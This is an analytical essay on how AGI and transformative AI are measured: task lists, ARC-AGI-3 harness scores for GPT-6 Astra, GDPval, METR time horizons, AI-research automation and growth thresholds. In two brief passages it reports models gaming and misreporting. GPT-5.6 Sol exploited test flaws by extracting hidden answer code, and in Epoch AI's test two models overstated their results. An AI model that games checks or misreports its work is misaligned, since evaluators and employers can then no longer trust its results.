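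The lists overlap only partly, so weighting every item equally emphasizes different abilities in each. Three of the ten abilities in the AGI Score concern memory, but only one of the ten faculties does. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI Score, while Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and networks. They illustrated their profiles with hypothetical systems. In their view, existing benchmarks can't yet support profiles of real systems and have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

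One profile they describe is a system that beats the human median on all ten faculties. Few people would manage this, though it may sound like an average person. If the faculties were unrelated, one adult in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to go together, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair (and normally distributed scores), only one adult in eleven would pass.

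### Lists of tasks

A test can also skip the theory of cognition and name some varied tasks. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on ten for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without making things up
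- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar
- make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize
- translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

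*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, an organisation for AGI researchers, says that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Three of the tasks are at prize-winning level, and a system has to do at least one of them to reach eight. Hardly any human could pass. Four of the tasks come from an earlier list of five by Marcus, whose fifth task, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, requires a body. Morris and colleagues made a point about Marcus's list that also applies here: failing such tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, but it is unclear whether passing them shows that it is.

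The forecasting website Metaculus needed criteria exact enough to settle a question. Its weaker question asks when a single system will be able to do all of the following:

- pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver award
- score at least 90% on a difficult set of Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to
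- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play.

The stronger question requires a system to do these things:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio
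- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware
- average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS on the first attempt.

Exact criteria can fail for reasons that have little to do with AI. For example, the Loebner Prize has stopped running. The limit on SAT exams in training data, read literally, could exclude a model that solves research problems in mathematics, because developers now train models on much of the public web, where old exams are easy to find. For the stronger question, the obstacle is the model car. The results OpenAI published when it launched GPT-6 Astra cover computer use, browsing, software, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but they don't show whether Astra could build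 the car or pass the two-hour Turing test, so they are not enough to resolve the question.

### How the combining rule decides the verdict

The table compares GPT-5 with two hypothetical systems. One scores 100% on eight abilities and 0% on two, and the other scores 80% on all ten. The GPT-5 results come from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Rule | Eight at 100%, two at 0% | Ten at 80% | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
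| Mean score | 80% | 80% | 57% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Abilities at 75% or above | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The mean doesn't distinguish between the first two systems. The first would pass a rule that requires "most" abilities, or eight out of ten as in the Marcus and Brundage list. It would fail any rule that requires all of them, as both Metaculus questions do. The stronger question's MMLU requirement combines two of the rules by setting one threshold for the mean and another for the lowest score.

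A mean makes sense if strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, but not if a single weakness can stop the whole system from working, in which case a minimum makes sense. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to believe that weaknesses limit the whole system, because they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, yet they simply add up the scores. They acknowledge that a high total can hide a serious weakness, giving the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage and so would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total.

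Using the minimum score lets one faulty test decide the result. Suppose a system has all ten abilities, but each test has an independent 10% chance of failing it by mistake. The system would have about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of passing all ten tests and about a 93% chance of passing at least eight. A rule that allows two failures is much less sensitive to bad tests, but it also lets through a system that lacks two of the abilities. For deciding whether AI can stand in for a person, the better compromise is probably to require a high mean score and a minimum score well below the median.

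### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation bases its tests on a different idea of generality. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A test of this ability should measure how quickly a system learns something new and depend as little as possible on what it already knows.

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of small visual games with no instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *Schema* (2026) reports that 25 games are public, 55 are semi-private for the foundation's own evaluations, and 55 are private for its competition.

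The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the AI completes it in a actions, then

level score = (h / a)²

up to a maximum of 115%. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, which earns it 1%. Twenty actions would earn it 25%. Later levels of a game count for more than early ones.

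To set the baselines, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. The median excludes people who gave up, so a typical player scores below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

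### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). Brockman also told an interviewer, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, as he had said before (TechRadar, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'*).

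Neither of them named a definition, a test or a threshold. Bauschard notes that OpenAI itself made no official declaration, and reads Brockman's words as a claim that people may one day look back on this as the moment the era began. On that reading, nobody can check the claim yet.

Marcus responded to Huang by pointing to the ten tasks. On 10 September, the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed, from Turing's imitation game onwards. It found no generally accepted test of AGI, and some of the proposed abilities had never been tested in Astra. For the imitation game, its table relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

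Astra's results were also very uneven. Despite its near-perfect score on FrontierMath, it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) and 41.4% on AutomationBench (automating office work). These percentages are not on a common scale, so the gaps don't directly measure gaps in ability. Still, it would be hard to call these results a pass on a test that uses a minimum.

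OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came within days of the two statements and seemed to support them. But a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. The AGI Society sensibly concluded that abilities spread across several systems are not necessarily abilities of Astra. A test of breadth has to examine one system throughout, or a company could assemble an "AGI" from the best results of ten specialist systems.

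The best evidence for Brockman and Huang's view was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which OpenAI reported as 99.9% in its launch post. The ARC Prize Foundation also published that figure, along with a score of 62.7% for the same model on the same games. The foundation added that it was not claiming Astra was AGI and had said from the start that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

### Which score measures the system?

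The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory and prompts. OpenAI had investigated the issue in July, when its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record of the game grew too long. The model had to work out the game again before each move, using only its past moves and some brief notes. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old messages. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

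The foundation then tested Astra with both the standard harness and the "provider adapter". In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. The foundation also varied how much Astra reasoned before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
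|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two well-known scores were measured at different effort settings, maximum in one harness and high in the other. At high effort in both, the gap is 45 points instead of 37. Extra reasoning raised Astra's score a lot in the harness that discarded its earlier reasoning, but hardly at all in the one that kept it.

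Both runs used the same model, and the adapter did not contain solutions to the games. It let Astra keep what it had worked out. These facts count against the view in the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The standard harness may show what the model can do "by itself", but it imposes a handicap that no ordinary user needs to accept, since OpenAI uses both of the adapter's settings in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex.

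Researchers disagree about whether tests should count a model's tools and workarounds. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people will use the whole system and its parts may be impossible to separate. They admit that this makes a model's intelligence depend on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of workarounds, which they call "capability contortions". A model that copes with poor long-term memory by rereading a huge record may look general but still fail at work that takes weeks. The foundation holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, but it now reports both scores.

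For a comparison with people, 99.9% seems the fairer figure. Burnell and colleagues' rule is that people and machines should do a task under the same conditions, and the human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. A third harness the foundation tried did not meet this rule, because it let Astra write and run its own code. Astra built maze solvers and planners for individual games, while the human players had no such tools.

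The standard harness at least treats every company's model alike, but the choice of harness can change which model scores highest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the foundation's results from December. In the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. With a provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5%. A rule with a 90% threshold would therefore have to specify the harness, because otherwise a developer's choice of harness could determine whether its model passes.

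### How fast fixed tests go stale

In May 2026, two months after ARC-AGI-3 came out, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Astra scored 62.7% four months later. Models took a little longer to reach high scores on the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize (2025) listed 37.6% as the best verified score for a commercial model in December 2025. In the foundation's separate competition, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. The foundation now plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

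Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many disciplines, have risen in a similar way. The best model scored 8% in the paper that introduced the exam in early 2025. Astra scored 57.2% in September 2026, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The two later scores are for models with tools, which the models in the original paper didn't have, so part of the rise comes from the tools.

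A fixed test can still record when models reached a milestone, even after it becomes too easy to distinguish between newer models. For example, everyone can agree that in September 2026 models learned to play unfamiliar puzzle games about as efficiently as people. When designers then write a harder test, critics accuse them of moving the goalposts. That accusation is fair if someone promised that the old test would settle the question, but the ARC Prize Foundation made no such promise. It acknowledges that its games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, don't represent the complexity of the real world.

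Hendrycks and colleagues propose replacing the questions while keeping the list of abilities, which would avoid some of this. But a score from 2028 might then come from quite different questions than a score from 2025, so someone would have to show that the two sets were equally hard.

### Does breadth matter for transformation?

Evaluators can run breadth tests, like other capability tests, before a release. Morris and colleagues defined their levels by what a system could do, so that legal or social obstacles to using it would not affect its rating. Breadth tests also reveal gaps that one impressive result can hide. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. A model that can't plan, for example, would probably struggle with a long project. Burnell and colleagues add that researchers still need to establish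 how strongly each faculty predicts performance in practice.

AI could transform society without being broad. AlphaFold is superhuman at one task, and Karnofsky's detailed definition leaves room for narrow technologies such as autonomous weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI able to engineer a pandemic, or to attack power grids and financial systems, could arrive before AGI. A regulator who waited for a high AGI Score could miss all of these. Technology can also earn a great deal of money without being broad, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out with the example of the iPhone.

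A system with human-level breadth might still not be transformative. The AGI Score leaves out physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it does not directly predict automation. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

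None of these scores includes price, which also matters. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $18 for each game they completed, so Astra matched people at about nineteen times the cost, a ratio few employers would accept. However, if the price of this ability fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman found for five other benchmarks, Astra would cost the same as a person in about fourteen months.

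## Tests of whether AI can replace paid work and research

Employers constantly judge whether workers are worth their pay, so several people have defined human-level AI by the jobs it can do instead of by a list of abilities.

### Definitions that use jobs

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" in 2005 to replace the Turing test. As quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, the test requires AI to do the jobs people ordinarily do. The fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably would measure progress towards human-level AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks this test as even more demanding than having a robot earn a degree at a human university.

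OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans in most economically valuable work. Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and defines it using what he calls the Economic Turing Test. An agent passes the test for a particular job if an employer contracts it to do that job for one to three months and it then turns out to be a machine. According to *Economic Turing Test*, a summary of Mann's proposal, transformative AI has arrived when AI can pass the test for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs, or roughly the jobs that earn half of all wages. This threshold is close to the wage criterion in Karnofsky's detailed definition.

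*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) uses a stricter milestone of AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Definition | What counts | Required standard | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | Jobs people ordinarily do | Acceptable work | None (the fraction measures progress) |
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | Better than humans | "Most" |
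| Mann | Jobs, weighted by pay | Passes as a hired worker | 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Mainly non-physical occupations | Better than 90th-percentile professionals | All |

An AI as good as an average accountant would count towards Nilsson's and Mann's totals, but not towards the other two. The institute's test also covers "every" occupation, so a single difficult one can delay the whole milestone.

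These differences probably explain some of the disagreement about dates. Mann told Lenny's Newsletter that AI was likely to pass his test by 2027 or 2028. Assuming the institute's milestone is reached this century, its median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047. The institute polled both groups in April and May 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. Mann's test is harder in one respect, because it includes physical jobs.

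Mann's test is hard to run literally. Testers would have to deceive employers for months in hundreds of occupations, and employers would realize an agent was a machine if it finished a week's work in ten minutes. In a more practical version, testers would tell employers about the machine and record whether the employers renewed its contract.

### Counting a share of wages

A 50% threshold also needs a rule for jobs that AI can only partly do. Suppose there are three groups of jobs:

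| Group | Share of all wages | Share of its tasks AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 90% |
| B | 35% | 50% |
| C | 25% | 10% |

Weighting each task by the wages it earns gives 0.40 × 90% + 0.35 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 56%, so AI passes. But an employer who needs a whole job done might count a job only if AI can do nearly all of it. If AI has to cover 90% of a job's tasks, only group A counts and the total is 40%. If it has to cover 95%, the total is 0%.

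The all-or-nothing count is closer to Mann's test, since a month in the job would expose most of the tasks an agent can't do. But workers could still lose their jobs even if the result were 0%. An employer with ten workers from group A could give AI 90% of their tasks, have one person do the rest, and lay off the other nine, even though the AI couldn't do any of the jobs alone.

The base year matters too. Suppose AI takes over group A so completely that its workers earn nothing, while groups B and C stay the same. AI can now do only 20 of the remaining 60 points of wages, or 33%. The AI that passed at 56% on the task-weighted count would now fail, because group A's wages are no longer in the total. Mann's test therefore needs a fixed base year, as Karnofsky's definition has.

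### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GDPval is a shorter test of professional work. OpenAI chose 44 occupations, including compliance officers, film editors and real estate brokers, from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work and produced the document, spreadsheet or other deliverable for each. A model attempts the same task. Another professional compares the two results without knowing which is the model's, and either picks the better one or declares a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

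In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 led on GDPval, a set of 220 tasks, with 47.6%, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It did not report a GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the tasks independently, found that Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1, which makes Astra more efficient but not necessarily better at the work.

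Because ties count as successes, a model exactly as good as the professionals can score above 50%. If graders called a fifth of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, it would score 60%. GPT-5.4's 83.0% is well above that, but graders still preferred the human's work in 17% of comparisons. The score doesn't show whether the model's work in those comparisons had minor flaws or errors that would have lost a client.

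The mix of tasks also affects GDPval scores, and more plain-text tasks would have lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that in the first results, the model won only 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks, but 45% on Excel files, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint presentations.

A larger problem is that each task has clear instructions and ends with one deliverable, so the model doesn't have to work out what a client wants or adapt when the client changes the plan. Models completed the tasks about a hundred times faster than the professionals, not counting the time a person would need to check the work.

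The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The best GDPval score a month earlier was 19 times as high. Models have improved a great deal since, so the 2.5% is out of date, but the gap shows how much scores depend on which work is tested. Most projects in the index are bigger than a GDPval task, and many involve video, 3D models or several kinds of file that have to fit together.

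### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures how long a task an AI can do instead of comparing the quality of two deliverables. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
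2. It runs the model six times on each task, and reviewers look for cheating.
3. It fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
4. It finds the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

One can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. For a chance of 80%, (t/h)^β has to equal 1/4.

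The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon can often finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could divide the problems among themselves and work in parallel.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, as about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%. The second figure is surprisingly low. If the model had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, its success rate would halve with every 12 hours of task length:

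P(success) = 2^(−t/12), with t in hours

It would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 3.9 hours. METR's fitted curve is much flatter, with a β of about 0.59. The table extends both curves to higher success rates than METR reports.

| Required success rate | Task length with a constant failure rate | Task length on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 70 minutes |
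| 90% | 1.8 hours | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 53 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 19 seconds |

The 19-second figure is too uncertain to take literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. But the table shows that the same model may be able to do a day and a half's work at one level of reliability and only five minutes' work at a higher one.

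The curve is probably flat because a task's difficulty depends on more than its length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could tell in advance which tasks GPT-5 would always complete successfully could hand those over with some confidence, but one who couldn't would have to check all of its work.

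The best models have also become hard to measure. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks in its suite that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but only five of the 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from about 5 to 61 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but it still convinced her that her forecasts had been too low. In January she had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

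Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it exploiting flaws in the tests more often than it had caught any other public model evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. For a test of whether AI can replace workers, counting the attempts as failures seems right, since an employer who received a faked result would still need the work done.

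In November, METR published longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or about 40 hours, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress has therefore been near the top of Cotra's range.

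METR rejects the idea that its graph shows AI will soon replace a large proportion of office workers, though people often share it as evidence of this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also criticises this reading. METR gives three reasons. First, the people it times are new to the task, like a contractor on the first day, and an experienced employee would be faster. Second, the tasks come mostly from software and related fields, and METR expects time horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. Third, most jobs involve other people and goals that a computer can't score automatically, and models do worse on messier tasks.

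### Success rates on real work

OpenAI has published figures that show how much the messiness matters. Its *Research acceleration* (November 2026) tracks how its own researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks the agents completed without human intervention. The table's last column shows what METR's curve predicts for Opus 4.6 on benchmark tasks of similar length.

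| Time a person would need | OpenAI's agents, March 2026 | OpenAI's agents, October 2026 | Opus 4.6 on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | about 70% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | about 61% |

In October, OpenAI's researchers presumably had much stronger models than Opus 4.6, yet their agents succeeded less often. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

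Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from this kind of data that METR's trend badly overstates what AI can do. An extrapolation from ECI scores put the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this was 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes).

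Naam discusses the objection that some real requests are impossible. If 15% of the tasks people give an agent are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea doesn't work, the agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. On Opus 4.6's curve, that alone would cut the 80% horizon from 70 minutes to 7. Ratios like 133 are therefore weaker evidence about the models' ability than they seem.

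The objection is much weaker for the 50% horizon. Leaving out the impossible tasks would raise the October success rate from 46% to only 54% on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 35% to 41% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. The 50% horizon would then be around four hours, about a tenth of the one-working-week horizon estimated from METR's tasks. Naam seems to be right that there is a large gap, but wrong about its size. The agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled in seven months, so they are improving despite whatever limits them on real work.

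### Automating AI research

AI could transform society without replacing many workers if the workers it replaced were AI researchers. AI that did their work could speed up the development of better AI, which could then replace other people or make the scientific discoveries in Karnofsky's first description. But there are so few AI researchers that replacing them would barely change the result of a wage test. If they earned 0.1% of all wages, replacing every one would add 0.1 percentage points to Mann's total.

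How much AI can speed up research depends mainly on the parts it can't do. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Making 80% of the work ten times as fast speeds up the whole by a factor of 3.6. Even if that 80% took no time, the factor would be only 5, because people would still have to do the other 20%. OpenAI made a similar point in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Its researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to grow more slowly than either because research has many bottlenecks.

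In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition includes a task length but no success rate. In October, OpenAI's agents finished about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention. This doesn't contradict the announcement, since an intern can ask for help, but outsiders can't tell what success rate OpenAI required. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that goal will need a stated success rate.

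METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot of a more controlled method. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment rules out the possibility that better researchers chose the better model. But the result covers only one task, which had an unusually clear goal, and it measures the gain over an older model rather than over working without AI.

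METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that AI might be making AI progress at the company about twice as fast, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore rely on the estimate only if they trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

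None of these results shows that AI can come up with good research ideas. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results when they wrote them up.

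Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the problem, and both already had information about the human method. Their improvement is therefore weak evidence that they could have invented it. Any test of this kind goes out of date once developers train a model on text that describes the answer, so evaluators need a steady supply of new discoveries.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) avoided that problem by using two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few for a reliable success rate, but the results fit the pattern in METR's newer tasks, in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, but METR still rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline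 above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below" a year earlier.

So AI has sped up the parts of research with clear goals far more than the choice of what to work on. By the formula above, that choice will increasingly limit overall speed as the other parts get faster. A test of research automation should therefore include open-ended questions, even though experts have to grade the answers by hand.

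### From ability to employment

AI that can do a job may still not replace the person doing it, because the law may require a human, customers may prefer one, or the AI may cost too much. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents. Over 250 working days, that would be $5.75 million, which few employers would pay to replace one worker. OpenAI can afford it, and still describes humans as central to its research.

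AI can also change a job long before it is able to do all of it. Suppose a task takes a person H hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and checking its work takes v hours. If the check catches every failure and the person then starts again from scratch, delegating the task saves

pH − v hours

on average. Delegation is worthwhile, apart from the cost of the agent, once p is greater than v/H. For a six-hour task that takes an hour to check, this threshold is 17%. OpenAI's March success rate of 13% would have wasted about 13 minutes per task, while the October rate of 35% would have saved 66. The agents still failed most of the time, but they had become worth using.

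An AI agent is less useful if people can't reliably spot its failures. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but someone who receives legal advice or a medical diagnosis may not discover an error for years. In those cases, an agent that is right 80% of the time could be worse than useless. Two jobs on which AI gets the same GDPval score could therefore be automated at very different speeds, depending on how quickly and cheaply people can check the work.

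For these reasons, GDPval is a weak guide to how many jobs will disappear. GPT-5.4 matched or beat professionals in 83% of comparisons in March 2026, but far fewer than 83% of the jobs in those 44 occupations had disappeared by December. OpenAI's records of how often agents finish real tasks are probably a better guide, because those tasks include the unclear instructions and missing context that GDPval leaves out. The records would be even more useful if companies also tracked how long people spent checking the work and how often they missed a mistake.

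## Tests based on economic growth

Economic growth is a broader measure than records of which tasks agents complete, because it includes anything people pay for, not only the tasks someone thought to record. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, defines transformative AI by its observed economic impact because AI might pass every test on a list and still fail at work nobody had thought to include. Statistics offices measured growth long before AI, so there is a baseline to compare new growth figures with.

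### Where the thresholds come from

Most growth tests use gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. The usual thresholds are based on how much growth accelerated with the Industrial Revolution. In a definition that nostramus quotes on Metaculus, Ajeya Cotra estimates that GWP grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. She defines transformative AI as software that causes another tenfold acceleration. Since the world economy now grows by 2–3% a year, that means growth of 20–30% a year. *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) uses the top of this range, 30%, as its threshold for "explosive growth".

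The Forecasting Research Institute used a lower threshold in its 2022 forecasting tournament. As Hadshar reports, its follow-up survey defined transformative AI as any scenario in which the world's real GDP in one year exceeds 115% of its highest level in any earlier year.

Doubling times make these rates easier to picture. An economy that grows at a rate g doubles in

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years

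| Growth per year | Doubling time | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 years | World before 1700 |
| 1% | 70 years | World after 1850 |
| 3% | 23.4 years | World average since 1900 |
| 15% | 5.0 years | Forecasting Research Institute's threshold |
| 20% | 3.8 years | Bottom of Cotra's range |
| 30% | 2.6 years | Davidson's threshold |

Some tests are defined directly by how long gross world product (GWP) takes to double. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines a "slow takeoff" as one in which GWP doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

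Cotra's definition has a condition that these rules leave out. The software has to cause the acceleration "assuming that it is used everywhere that it would be economically profitable". Like Karnofsky's jobs-and-wages description, the definition therefore concerns what AI could do, so published GDP figures can't settle whether it has been met. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* considers the possibility that governments keep AI out of fields such as housing and medicine. Very powerful AI tools might then meet Cotra's definition without producing 15% growth.

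People also seem to respond to the word "transformative" even when they have a number in front of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey asked for the probability of transformative AI by 2070, using the 15% definition. It also asked, without the label, for the probability that world GDP would pass the same threshold by 2100. These are the median answers:

| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
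|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| Experts in the field | 15% | 5% |

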